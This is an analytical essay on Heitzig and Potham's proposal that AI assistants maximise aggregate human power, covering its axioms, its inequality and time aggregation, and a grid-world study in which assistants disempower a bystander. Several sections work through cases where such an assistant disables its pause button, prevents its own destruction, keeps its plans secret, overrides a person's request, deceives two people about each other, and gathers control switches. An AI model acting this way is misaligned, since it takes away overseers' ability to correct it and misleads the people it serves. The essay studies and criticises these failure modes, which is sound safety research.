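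If an assistant underestimates how well people choose, it can take options away from them and still calculate that it has increased their power. For a person whose true $\beta$ is 3, the best menu has 19 options and gives them 2.40 bits of individual power. An assistant that thinks their $\beta$ is 1 would offer two options, which would give them only 0.86 bits. If it thinks their $\beta$ is below about 0.88, it would offer only one option.

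Overestimating people also does harm. An assistant that assumed a $\beta$ of 5 would offer the same person 147 options. They would get what they wanted only 12% of the time, and their power would be 1.10 bits. This is the wishful thinking that Heitzig and Potham warn about. But people can detect this error more easily than underestimation, because they can see that the menu is too long and complain, whereas someone who is shown two options may never learn that there were others.

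The assistant may also find it hard to discover its own mistake. To tell whether someone chose wrongly, it would have to know what they wanted, and Heitzig and Potham designed their assistant to have no beliefs about that. Suppose a person presses "tea" on half the days and "coffee" on the other half. They may be choosing accurately and want each drink equally often, or they may be pressing at random. Heitzig and Potham suggest estimating $\beta$ from observations, and cite research that classifies mental workload from brain recordings. Researchers could also give volunteers known goals and count their mistakes, but the results might not apply to other people or in other situations.

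Designers can reduce the damage by checking how a decision performs under several values of $\beta$. If a person's $\beta$ might be either 1 or 3, a menu of six options would leave them about half a bit below the best menu whichever value was right, while a menu designed for the wrong value would leave them more than 1.5 bits below it. Asking for confirmation is safer because an unnecessary question only wastes a moment, whereas a missing option can put a goal out of reach. If an assistant assumes a 10% error rate and asks once, but the true rate is 1%, the person's capability falls only from 0.9801 to 0.9796.

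Horter and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger in their own method, which lets a language model discount people's explicitly stated preferences. They defend it by arguing that it applies only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. An assistant that shortens menus needs at least as strong a justification, because it acts before the person has chosen anything.

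### More rational or only more predictable

The behaviour model also gives the assistant a reason to change people. Heitzig and Potham let $\beta$ depend on the situation, so the assistant gains by bringing people into situations where they choose well. If someone's $\beta$ rises from 3 to 4 because they have more time or a quieter room, their chance of picking the right option out of ten rises from 69% to 86%. Heitzig and Potham also expect the assistant to provide useful information and teach people skills.

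A higher $\beta$ makes people act more consistently on their beliefs, which helps only if those beliefs are sound. In the lift example, the mistaken person would do better to toss a coin than to follow their own judgement. The assistant's model includes this effect, so the assistant would try to correct the belief before encouraging the person to act on it more consistently. An assistant whose own beliefs about the lift were wrong might do the opposite.

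People can also become more predictable without getting better at pursuing their goals. Suppose a drinks machine works perfectly, but a person presses the right button only 60% of the time. With $\zeta = 2$, an assistant could raise the person's individual power by training them to press "tea" every time, whatever they wanted. Rewiring a machine with 60% reliability to serve only tea could also raise individual power. Training, however, would change the person, and goal revelation would fall to zero.

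By this measure, teaching the person to read the labels would be better than instilling the habit only if it raised their accuracy above about 71%, the same threshold as for the machine. If lessons could raise it only to 70%, the assistant would instil the habit instead.

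## How should power be combined across people, time and uncertainty?

An assistant that looks after one person's power can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a preprint by Claire Yang and colleagues, measured how often this happens in a simulated five-by-five grid, which the assistant shares with a user it tries to help and a bystander its objective ignores. Boxes can block both people, and only the assistant can move the boxes.

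The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. In each layout they trained one assistant to raise the user's influence and another to help with the user's inferred goal. They measured influence as the mutual information between a person's first move and their position three steps later when everyone moves at random, so it is not a channel capacity. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less influence beside the trained assistant than beside one that acted at random.

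| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's influence | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the first kind of assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. The last row shows how much the assistant's objective matters. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated their movements as interference. The other assistant calculated the user's influence as if the bystander moved at random, so it had less to gain from freezing them. Neither assistant valued the bystander's influence, so the second assistant's lower rate seems to come from this assumption.

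The percentages measure how often the bystander lost influence, not how much. The layouts are also unusual, because the program that generated them starts the user boxed in. An assistant acting at random sometimes frees a trapped bystander. In another layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box and the trained assistant leaves the box there, which counts as disempowerment even though the assistant did nothing to reduce the bystander's influence.

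An obvious remedy is to train the assistant on the sum of the two people's influence. The researchers tried this in 110 further layouts, in 106 of which an assistant trained only on the user's influence had disempowered the bystander. Training on the sum raised the bystander's influence in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. The sum gave both people equal weight, and the preprint notes that the data don't determine whom to prioritise. An assistant maximising a plain sum would also take one person's last bit of influence to give slightly more than one bit to someone who already had twenty.

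### From individual powers to one number

Heitzig and Potham use axioms to decide how to combine people's individual powers into present aggregate power, $P$. The first four resemble their axioms for combining goals. $P$ depends only on people's individual powers (P0), not on who has which (P1). It changes continuously and rises whenever anyone's power rises (P2), which rules out judging a situation only by its least powerful person. If someone has the same power in two situations, the level of that power doesn't affect which situation ranks higher (P3). By Debreu's theorem, $P$ must then be based on a sum of terms $f(I_h)$, one for each person $h$.

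P0 leaves out what people can do only as a group. A union may be able to stop a factory even if no single member can. Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative that would also measure each group's capability to achieve collective goals, but they don't develop it.

Under P4, adding a person with unlimited power leaves $P$ unchanged, so the term $f(I_h)$ must approach zero as a person's power grows without limit. Since $f(I_h)$ also rises with power, it is negative for anyone whose power is finite, and each such person lowers the sum.

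P5 concerns delays. If a delay multiplies everybody's capabilities by the same factor, the ranking of situations must not change. In the formula for individual power, such a delay subtracts the same number of bits from everyone. Up to constants, only three kinds of function keep the ranking the same:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad f(x) = 2^{\xi x}, \qquad f(x) = -2^{-\xi x}, \qquad \text{with } \xi > 0.$$

The next two axioms are about inequality. Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise $P$ (P6), and some losses must be so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can offset them (P7). Heitzig and Potham use either axiom to select the third function, but P4 has already selected it, because the other two functions grow without limit instead of approaching zero. Dropping P6 and P7 therefore changes nothing, so anyone who finds the result too egalitarian would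 have to give up P4 or P5.

Finally, when there is only one person, $P$ must add up across independent situations (P8). As with individual power, this requires a logarithm:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

With $\xi = 1$, one person's $P$ equals their individual power. If two people have 3 bits and 1 bit of power, the sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625, so $P \approx 0.68$. If they have 2 bits each, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, so $P = 1$. The equal pair scores higher, although both pairs have 4 bits in total.

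P5 has a problem under coverage, the condition that everyone has always attained at least one goal. Suppose two people have each attained one goal, and the first has one other certain goal (1 bit in total) while the second has three (2 bits in total). With $\zeta = 2$, a delay that halves the capabilities for the unattained goals reduces the first person's power by 0.68 bits and the second's by 1.19, so it no longer subtracts the same amount from everyone. One could instead require directly that subtracting the same number of bits from everyone leaves the ranking unchanged. That gives the same formula, but the argument from delays no longer supports it.

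### The link with inequality measures

Welfare economists use similar functions to compare distributions of income. Such a function has constant absolute inequality aversion if its rankings stay the same when everyone's income rises by the same amount, and constant relative inequality aversion if they stay the same when everyone's income rises by the same percentage. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham pointed out that their function has the first property for bits and the second for the effective number of goals, $2^{I_h}$. The two go together because giving everyone one more bit doubles everyone's effective number of goals.

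Economists often describe an unequal distribution by the amount that would be just as good if everyone had it. For two people with 3 bits and 1 bit of power, this amount depends on $\xi$.

| Inequality aversion $\xi$ | Equal power with the same $P$ |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.00 bits each |
| 0.5 | 1.83 bits each |
| 1 | 1.68 bits each |
| 2 | 1.46 bits each |
| 5 | 1.20 bits each |
| Very large | 1.00 bit each |

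The parameter therefore moves the measure from the average towards the minimum. Even when the parameter is near zero, the formula favours people with few options, because doubling 2 options to 4 counts as much as doubling 200 to 400.

All this assumes that a bit means the same for everyone. Suppose two people have 2 bits each, and a modeller divides each of the first person's goals into ten versions that the person can choose between. The first person's measured power rises to 5.32 bits, and a small gain for them now counts a tenth as much as the same gain for the second person. An inequality-averse assistant would shift its help to the second person, whose goals the modeller described in less detail.

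### Protecting a person's last choice

Because each person's term can rise no higher than zero, there is a limit to how much good an assistant can do by helping those who already have power. Heitzig and Potham prove that if

$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1,$$

then reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0 cannot be made up by raising $k$ other people from 1 bit each to any level.

With $\xi = 1$, the limit is one other person. Two people with 1 bit each contribute 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 to the sum. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1. The other still contributes a positive amount, however powerful they become, so the sum rises and $P$ falls.

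With two others, the protection fails. The sum starts at 1.5 and becomes $1 + 2 \times 2^{-x}$ after the loss, where $x$ is the new power of each of the others in bits. It falls below 1.5 once they each have more than 2 bits (four options). With a million others, the protection fails if each gains about 1.4 millionths of a bit.

Heitzig and Potham connect this result to the idea of minimal individual rights, and they acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme. The aversion is strong between two people, but it gives an individual very little protection in a large population. A right, as people usually understand it, holds however many others would gain slightly from violating it. To protect one person's last bit of power from the gains of eight billion others, $\xi$ would have to be about 33. At that setting, $P$ depends almost entirely on the power of the least powerful.

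The protection is stronger when the people who gain are already powerful. At $\xi = 1$, unlimited gains for 512 people with 10 bits each cannot outweigh one person's loss of their last bit. Smaller losses are easier to offset. If someone with 20 certain options loses one, the assistant can make up for it by giving two more to another person with 20, or five more to a person with 40.

### Dividing a resource

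Suppose an assistant has four units of a resource to divide between two people, and each unit gives its recipient 1 bit of power. With $\xi = 1$, an equal split scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.68, and giving everything to one person scores −0.09. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the assistant will generally divide a resource equally if a person's power grows in proportion to their share or more slowly. They think proportional growth is plausible for money that a person can use to pay others to make independent choices in their favour.

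Dividing a resource equally can be a mistake when small amounts are useless. In one example, half a dose of a medicine does nothing, and a full dose gives 2 bits of power to a patient who otherwise has none. Splitting one dose scores −1 and giving it to one patient scores −0.32, so the assistant would give one patient the full dose.

In less extreme cases, the decision can depend on $\xi$. Heitzig and Potham (2025) give the example of a resource whose effect on power grows with the square of the amount, so one unit gives 1 bit and half a unit gives a quarter of a bit. The assistant gives the whole unit to one person if $\xi = 1$, but splits it equally if $\xi = 4$.

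People also differ in how much they can do with a resource, as Sen has long stressed. Suppose one person gains one bit from each unit, while another, who uses a wheelchair in a town full of steps, needs two units for each bit. The assistant has six units, and $\xi = 1$.

| Units for each person | Their power | $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 bits | 1.06 |
| 2.67 and 3.33 | 2.67 and 1.67 bits | 1.08 |
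| 2 and 4 | 2 and 2 bits | 1.00 |

The best split gives more to the person who needs more, but it doesn't make the two people's power equal, because each unit adds less to that person's power. A larger $\xi$ would bring their power closer to equal.

Assistants that each follow the measure within their own area can make the overall distribution worse. Suppose that at work one person has 1 bit and another has 2, while at home the first has 2 bits and the second has 1. If the two areas are independent, each person has 3 bits overall, and $P = 2$. An assistant responsible only for the workplace would raise $P$ there by shifting half a bit from the second person to the first, so that both have 1.5 bits at work. Overall they would then have 3.5 and 2.5 bits, and $P$ would fall to about 1.9.

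This is possible because $P$ is not additive across independent situations when there is more than one person. In the example, work and home each score 0.42 before the change, which comes to 0.83 instead of 2. Heitzig and Potham note that they can't require additivity for several people because it would conflict with P5. A designer therefore can't assess each area of life separately and add the results.

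### Who is counted

When $\xi = 1$, one person with 3 bits of power gives $P = 3$. $P$ is 2 for two such people, 1 for four and 0 for eight. Adding anyone with finite power lowers $P$ because the sum gains another positive term.

This follows from the axioms, so it holds for any formula that satisfies them. By P4, adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing. By P2, reducing that person's power to any finite level must then lower $P$. In terms of population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes, every additional life with finite power counts as a loss.

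This has different implications for an assistant depending on whether the modeller keeps dead people on the list. Suppose two people have 3 bits each and one dies. If the dead person is removed from the list, $P$ rises from 2 to 3. If they stay on it with 0 bits, $P$ falls to −0.17. Heitzig and Potham use a fixed list in their formal model, so the assistant has no incentive to remove anyone.

A fixed list has the opposite effect for births. If a family consists of one person with 3 bits, and a possible child is on the list from the start with 0 bits, $P$ is −0.17. It rises to 2 if the child is born and grows up to have 3 bits. But somebody has to decide which possible people to list, and their number has no natural limit. If the list includes only living people, a birth lowers $P$ and the assistant has a reason to discourage it.

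Dividing the sum by the number of people would remove the penalty for size, but it would violate P4, because adding a person with unlimited power would raise the score. Removing a weaker person would also raise it. Two people with 3 bits and 1 bit of power would score 1.68, but the stronger person alone would score 3. Heitzig and Potham expect very large settings to raise problems of population ethics and the question of who counts as human, and they leave both open.

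### Power over time

An assistant's actions usually affect people's power at many later moments. Heitzig and Potham first combine the values of $P$ along one trajectory into a number $T$. $T$ depends only on those values (T1), changes continuously with them and rises when any of them rises (T2). If two trajectories have the same value at some moment, that value doesn't affect which one ranks higher (T3). Putting the same extra value at the start of both doesn't affect the ranking either (T5), and moving a higher value earlier raises $T$ (T6). T7 repeats the condition about delays, and T8 requires additivity for a single person who acts once.

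They conclude that $T$ must take one of three forms. The first adds up the discounted values of $P$, the second favours trajectories with high peaks, and the third favours steady ones. They choose the third, to discourage the assistant from trading power at one time for power at another:

$$T = -\log_2 \sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}.$$

Here $t$ is the present moment, $\gamma_r$ is the assistant's discount factor, and $\eta > 0$ sets how averse the assistant is to inequality between moments. Over two moments with $\gamma_r = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$, a steady $P$ of 2 gives $T = 1.07$. A $P$ of 3 followed by 1 gives 0.80, and 1 followed by 3 gives 0.71.

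Of the three forms, only the steady form seems to satisfy the remaining axiom, T4. Under T4, adding a final moment in which everyone has unlimited power must change nothing, but in the first two forms it would make the total infinite. A designer who preferred to add up $P$ over time would therefore have to reject T4.

Under T4, each additional moment with finite power also lowers $T$, as each additional person does under P4, so the assistant may prefer a future that ends early, even if it ends badly. Suppose one person has 3 bits, with $\xi = \eta = 1$ and $\gamma_r = 0.9$.

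| What happens | $T$ |
|---|---|
| The person keeps 3 bits for fifty moments | −0.31 |
| They drop to 0 bits at the second moment and the model ends there | −0.04 |
| They drop to 0 bits at the second moment and stay there for the other 48 | −3.18 |

The second future scores highest because the formula treats the missing moments as if the person had unlimited power in them. A modeller can prevent this by giving every trajectory the same length and repeating the last state where necessary, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do in their model. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person who falls into a permanent coma likewise stays in that state forever. The axioms do not require this, so the modeller has to build it in.

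### Uncertain futures

The last step combines the possible trajectories into long-term aggregate power, $L$. Heitzig and Potham assume that $L$ depends only on the probabilities of the different values of $T$ (L1), and that it changes continuously and rises when those values rise (L2). With an independence axiom (L3), they can again use the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Adding a condition about delays (L4) and one about additivity (L5) leaves three possible forms for $L$.

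Suppose $T$ will be either 3 or 1, each with probability 1/2. The neutral form takes the average, which is 2. The form that welcomes risk gives log₂((2³ + 2¹)/2) ≈ 2.32. The form that avoids risk gives

$$-\log_2 \frac{2^{-3} + 2^{-1}}{2} \approx 1.68.$$

No axiom here corresponds to T4, so all three forms are possible. Heitzig and Potham choose the one that avoids risk because they want the assistant to reduce uncertainty. With a parameter $\rho > 0$ for the strength of this aversion, the formula is

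$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[2^{-\rho T}\right],$$

where the average covers all trajectories that can follow from the present state. Since $2^{-T}$ is the discounted sum in the formula for $T$, this averages that sum raised to the power $\rho$.

Rare disasters can dominate the result. If $T$ is 3 with probability 99% and −10 with probability 1%, the average is 2.87, but $L$ is −3.37 when $\rho = 1$. The assistant would accept a guaranteed $T$ of −3, which is 6 bits worse than the likely outcome, to avoid the 1% risk. That caution may be welcome when the risk is real, but if the probability comes from an error in the assistant's model, people would lose a great deal of power for no reason.

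The case $\rho = 1$ is much easier to compute. Call $2^{-\eta P(s)}$ the shortfall at one moment, and let $D(s) = 2^{-L(s)}$ be the expected total of discounted shortfalls from state $s$ onwards. Then

$$D(s) = 2^{-\eta P(s)} + \gamma_r\, \mathbb{E}[D(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the second term is left out once the interaction has ended. This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. For example, suppose $P$ is 1 now and will be 0 or 2 at the next and final moment, with equal probability. With $\eta = 1$ and $\gamma_r = 0.9$, $D$ is 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 1.0625, so $L \approx -0.09$.

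For any other $\rho$, this recursion fails, and the assistant may change its mind about a plan even when it learns nothing new. For example, suppose $\rho = 2$, $\gamma_r = 0.9$ and the present shortfall is 1. At the next moment, the assistant can choose between a certain shortfall of 1.2 and an even gamble between 0.2 and 1.8. Planning ahead, it compares (1 + 0.9 × 1.2)² ≈ 4.33 for the certain option with an average of 4.13 for the gamble, so it plans to gamble. When it has to choose, the earlier shortfall no longer counts, so it compares 1.2² = 1.44 with an average of 1.64 and takes the certain option. With $\rho = 1$, the present shortfall adds the same amount to both sides, so this reversal can't happen.

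### What the axioms settle

| Step | Fixed by the axioms | Left to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Combining people | The form of $P$ | $\xi$, and who is on the list |
| Combining moments | The form of $T$, if T4 holds | $\eta$, $\gamma_r$, and how to treat futures that end early |
| Combining uncertain futures | Three possible forms of $L$ | The form that avoids risk, and $\rho$ |
| Order of the steps | Nothing | People first, then time, then uncertainty |

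The parameters can change decisions as much as the form does. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham required $\eta$ to be greater than 1, but the 2026 version requires only that it be positive. Suppose two people can either take turns having 1 bit and 2 bits of power, or both have 1 bit first and 2 bits later. With $\xi = 1$ and no discounting, an assistant prefers that they take turns if $\eta = 2$, is indifferent if $\eta = 1$, and prefers that their power increase at the same time if $\eta = 0.5$.

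### People first or lives first

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe a different order. The assistant first calculates $T$ separately for each person, using their individual power in place of $P$ and a discount factor $\gamma_{rh}$ in place of $\gamma_r$. It combines the possible values of this $T_h$ into a lifetime figure, $L_h$, and only then combines the figures of different people:

$$L_h(s) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[2^{-\rho T_h}\right], \qquad L'(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi L_h(s)}.$$

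The discount factor $\gamma_{rh}$ can differ between people, for example to reflect life expectancy. If it is the same for everyone and equals $\gamma_r$, the two orders agree when $\xi = \eta = \rho = 1$, because both then add up the same shortfalls across all people and moments.

Otherwise they can disagree about who should have power and when. The next table shows two people at two moments, with $\xi = \eta = 2$, $\rho = 1$ and no discounting. Every row contains two values of 3 bits and two of 1 bit.

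| How power is distributed | People first ($L$) | Lives first ($L'$) |
|---|---|---|
| They take turns having 3 bits and 1 bit | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| One always has 3 bits, the other always 1 | 2.83 | 1.99 |
| Both have 3 bits, then both have 1 | 1.99 | 2.83 |

Combining people first makes the assistant indifferent between the first two rows, because both have one stronger and one weaker person at each moment. This method ignores whether the weaker person is always the same, so it treats a permanent underclass as no worse than a society in which people change places. Combining power over each person's life first avoids this when $\xi$ is above 1 (with $\rho = 1$), but it ignores whether everyone is weak at the same time, when nobody could help anyone else.

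The orders also differ over fair lotteries. Suppose an assistant has one device that would give either of two people 3 bits and leave the other with 1. If the assistant combines people first, tossing a coin scores no higher than picking someone, because the result is equally unequal either way. If it combines lives first, with $\xi = 2$ and $\eta = \rho = 1$, picking someone scores 1.91 and tossing a coin scores 2.36, because the coin gives each person a chance of getting the device.

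Heitzig and Potham give four reasons, which they call mostly pragmatic, for combining power across people first. This gives a figure for everyone's power at one moment, which is useful for comparing generations or for comparing humanity with AI systems. It also gives a reward for each moment that standard reinforcement learning can use when $\rho = 1$. Designers could use the same figures as a constraint, allowing an assistant to serve an individual only if its actions don't reduce aggregate power in the long run. Finally, this order is more common in the economics of growth and climate change, whereas philosophers writing about welfare more often consider whole lives.

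The first and last reasons are strongest over periods longer than a lifetime, when few people are present throughout. An assistant in a school or a care home works with the same people for years, so it matters more there whether the same person always has the least power.

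## What would a capable agent do if human power were its objective?

Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant that raises long-term aggregate human power, $L$, to follow instructions, make binding commitments and usually let people pause it. They offer proofs of some of these predictions in very simple models and present others as hypotheses. Their equations also imply less welcome behaviour, such as overriding a request that would leave the person with fewer options.

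### Why not always take the best-scoring action?

Heitzig and Potham propose that the assistant use soft maximisation:

$$\pi_r(a \mid s) \propto \left(\mathbb{E}\left[2^{-L(s')}\right]\right)^{-\beta_r}.$$

Here $\pi_r(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the assistant takes action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and $\beta_r$ sets how strongly the assistant favours better scores. If two actions each lead to a single known result and one result has an $L$ 1 bit higher, the assistant is $2^{\beta_r}$ times as likely to take that action. With $\beta_r = 5$, it takes the better of the two 97% of the time.

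Holding back helps because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and the world model will contain errors. An assistant that pushed $L$ as high as possible could end up in situations where $L$ is high only because of these mistakes. But a lower $\beta_r$ also makes the assistant more likely to take actions that it correctly predicts will harm people, so the designer has to balance the two risks.

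Soft maximisation gives little protection against large errors. If a mistake makes a harmful action look 3 bits better than a harmless one, an assistant with $\beta_r = 5$ is 32,768 times as likely to choose the harmful one. The best action also becomes less likely as the number of alternatives grows. If 1,000 alternatives are each 1 bit worse, the same assistant takes the best action only 3% of the time.

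If $L$ serves only as a limit on an assistant with another task, Heitzig and Potham suggest permitting an action only if the expected future is at least as good as one in which aggregate power stays at its present level forever. This rule still allows serious gambles. If $P$ is 1 bit now and $\eta = 1$, the assistant may accept a one-in-three chance of reducing $P$ to 0 forever, provided $P$ otherwise rises to 2 forever. If every available action lowers aggregate power, the rule permits none of them.

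### Making commitments

People can often achieve more if they know how an assistant will respond. Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe a person who wants the assistant to do either task A or task B and can press one of two buttons. The table shows the person's power if they make no mistakes and $\zeta = 2$.

| What the assistant does | Capability for A and B | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Promises beforehand what each button will do | 1 and 1 | 1 bit |
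| Does A whatever the person presses | 1 and 0 | 0 bits |
| Responds to the buttons without explaining them | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 bit |

The promise scores highest if the person uses it well. If the person's accuracy is below 71% (the same threshold as for the drinks machine), always doing A would score higher. An agent maximizing channel capacity would have no reason to explain the buttons, because the buttons affect the outcome just as much whether or not the person knows what they do.

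The 2025 assumption that people expect the worst of the assistant strengthens the case for commitments. Suppose a person can give a letter to the assistant, which would always deliver it on time, or take it themselves, with a 60% chance of arriving in time. A promise to deliver the letter on time would raise the capability of someone who expects the worst from 0.6 to 1, because they would otherwise take it themselves. The promise adds nothing for someone who already trusts the assistant and would hand the letter over anyway.

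The 2026 version replaces this assumption with a weaker one, that people give some probability to every action the assistant has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham state a theorem that, with a single, perfectly rational person, an assistant that fully maximises $L$ does best to commit at the start to the policy it would otherwise have followed. They argue that the person could still act as before and get the same results, or use their knowledge of the policy to do better.

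The argument works for the person's power in any given situation, but the proof leaves out the possibility that a better-informed person ends up in different situations. Suppose an assistant can drive a person to a town, where they can choose among eight places, or to a remote cabin, where they have no further choices. If the person walks instead, they reach the cabin 60% of the time and the town otherwise. They trust the assistant to take them where they ask. In the next table, all nine destinations are equally likely goals, $\zeta = 2$, $\xi = \eta = \rho = 1$, $\gamma_r = 0.9$, and the person's goals are not discounted. The table covers the moments of decision, arrival and final destination. A lower expected shortfall means a higher $L$.

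| The assistant's policy | Power when the person decides | Expected total shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Always drives to the town, without saying so | 3.00 bits | 1.05 |
| Commits to always driving to the town | 3.06 bits | 1.09 |
| Commits to driving wherever the person asks | 3.17 bits | 1.12 |

The assistant scores best by keeping its plan secret, because if it announced the plan, people who wanted the cabin would walk, and some would reach a place with fewer options. The theorem therefore fails here, although its conclusion would hold for an assistant scored only on the person's power at the moment of decision.

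The example also shows that the assistant may have no reason to obey a request once someone has made it. Its policy compares only what can follow each action, and more can follow from arriving in the town. Even with $\beta_r = 5$, if someone asked to go to the cabin, it would drive them to the town 96% of the time. An earlier promise would bind it, but in this case it prefers not to make one. An assistant that deals with the same people repeatedly has another reason to obey, because they may behave differently after it ignores a request. Heitzig and Potham's behaviour model allows for such changes.

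A real assistant could not explain its whole policy. Heitzig and Potham suggest a method for an assistant that has a limited number of buttons to label. It starts by choosing one random goal per button and finding the best policy for that goal. The procedure then assigns every other goal to the button whose policy serves it best, improves each button's policy for its new set of goals, and repeats these two steps.

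### Pausing and destroying the assistant

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it, pause it or shut it down. Heitzig and Potham hope that corrigibility will follow from the objective, so designers won't have to add it as a separate rule. In their model, a person can attain an effective number of goals $y$ while the assistant is running and a smaller number $x$ while it is not. A pause button stops the assistant until the person presses it again, and a destroy button stops it forever. The assistant decides which buttons work. It expects the person to keep it paused for a share $p$ of the time if they can, and to destroy it with probability $q$ at each step.

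A working button gives the person something extra to choose, but using it costs them the assistant's help. Heitzig and Potham conclude, partly from approximations and simulations, that an assistant that fully maximises $L$ will usually allow pausing and prevent destruction. With $\xi = \eta = 1$, their equations imply that a working pause button is better than none if

$$\gamma_r\, p < \frac{x+1}{y\,(y-x)}.$$

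The limit falls as the assistant becomes more useful. It also depends on how the modeller counts goals. The 2026 version describes $x$ and $y$ as bits of power, so each working button would double the person's effective number of goals. But its equations, like those of the 2025 version, add only one goal per button. The table shows the difference for $y = 100$ and $\gamma_r = 0.99$. The limits for the destroy button assume that the person hardly ever pauses the assistant.

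| Goals without the assistant | Highest $p$, if a button adds one goal | Highest $p$, if it doubles them | Highest $q$, if a button adds one goal | Highest $q$, if it doubles them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9.2% | No limit | 0.081% | 0.41% |
| 50 | 1.0% | No limit | 0.0097% | 0.17% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 11% | 0.0011% | 0.027% |

In the second row, the assistant gives the person only one extra bit of power. It disables a pause button that adds a single goal if the person would use it more than 1% of the time, but never disables one that doubles their goals. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham reported that in an example with $p = q = 1\%$, the assistant would disable both buttons only if the person could attain about one goal without it. Under the 2026 equations, that threshold is about 49 goals, so the assistant resists being paused much more readily than the earlier result suggested.

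This model is least reassuring when the assistant is faulty, which is when corrigibility matters most. The assistant decides by its own estimates of $x$ and $y$. If it greatly overrates its usefulness, it will disable the pause button, even though its overconfidence may be the reason someone wants to pause it. The model also treats the person's use of the buttons as random, so the assistant does not take an attempt to pause it as evidence that it is faulty. Nobody in the model can repair or replace a destroyed assistant, which makes destruction look like a greater loss than it would be if developers could install a better one.

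### Side effects they expect but have not proved

The 2026 version lists several further behaviours as hypotheses, some of which Heitzig and Potham had worked through in small examples in 2025. They expect the assistant to follow social norms that help people attain their goals. Where drivers keep right, an assistant that drove on the left would cause collisions and reduce people's power. If there were only one other driver, the assistant would commit to the right if that driver were used to keeping right, and could commit to either side if the driver had no habit. This reasoning supports norms that help people coordinate, but gives the assistant no reason to respect a custom that doesn't affect what anyone can achieve.

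The assistant may also gain power without aiming to. In one example, it opens a series of boxes containing switches that each control some part of the world. The person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The assistant hands over the switches with readable labels and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person can't use would delay opening the next box. If each box held ten switches and the person could read four of them, the assistant would have 30 switches after five boxes and the person would have 20. The assistant would use its own switches only if that helped it open more boxes.

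Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether this is a problem if people's power also grows. But it makes people more dependent on the assistant continuing to work as intended. Soft maximisation adds another risk because it gives every action some probability, including using a switch that destroys the world. If later boxes were more likely to contain such a switch, the assistant would eventually do better to stop opening boxes. Heitzig and Potham suggest that it could plan as if it made more mistakes than it does.

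Another hypothesis is that the assistant may mislead people about each other. Suppose two people each have one goal and can either cooperate or defect. If both defect, each succeeds with probability 1/6, and if both cooperate, with probability 3/4. If only one defects, that person is certain to succeed and the other succeeds with probability 1/3. Each person therefore does better by doing the opposite of what the other will do. When both have correct beliefs, one defects and the other cooperates. If the assistant convinces each of them that the other will defect, both cooperate. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, this raises $P$ from −3.32 to −1.83 bits.

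Heitzig and Potham think the better result might justify the deception. But the example ends after one choice, so it leaves out what happens when the two people discover that the assistant misled them. As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the assistant when people's beliefs about each other differ from its predictions. This penalty would not cover false beliefs about the assistant, such as the passenger's belief that it will drive to the cabin.

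The assistant would also be very cautious about giving people things they could use to harm themselves. In another 2025 example, it can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. The person has 100 effective goals without the pill, and having it adds at most one. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the assistant provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step. Few people would object to that, but the same calculation applies to a motorbike. If a motorbike added ten goals and an accident caused a permanent coma, the assistant would withhold it unless the risk of an accident was below about one in 100,000 per step.

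### Planning for the assistant's own failure

Heitzig and Potham suggest including a chance of failure in the assistant's world model, to stop people becoming too dependent on it. Suppose the assistant can do everything for a person, which gives them 5 bits of power while it works and 0 after it fails. Teaching them instead gives them 4 bits while it works and 3 after it fails. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and $\xi = \eta = 1$, the assistant would do everything itself if its world model included no chance of failure. It would teach the person if the model's probability of permanent failure were above about 0.04% per step. Heitzig and Potham propose assuming a failure rate above $1 - \gamma_r$, which is 1% here.

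They also suggest including a chance that the assistant becomes corrupted and starts minimising human power. An uncorrupted assistant would then have a reason not to collect tools that a corrupted one could misuse. In the calculation, $P$ changes sign while the assistant is corrupted, and the value of the future changes sign at the moment of corruption.

This works in the 2025 version, where the value of the future is a discounted total. In the 2026 version, the value is the logarithm $L$, and changing its sign distorts the result. If aggregate power stays at $P$ forever, with $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and $\eta = 1$, the future has $L = P - 6.64$ with a sound assistant and $L = P + 6.64$ with a corrupted one. When the assistant averages over possible futures, it therefore gives the corrupted one 10,000 times too little weight. Replacing the discounted total inside $L$ with a discounted average would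 remove the 6.64 and correct the error.

### An experiment with a locked door

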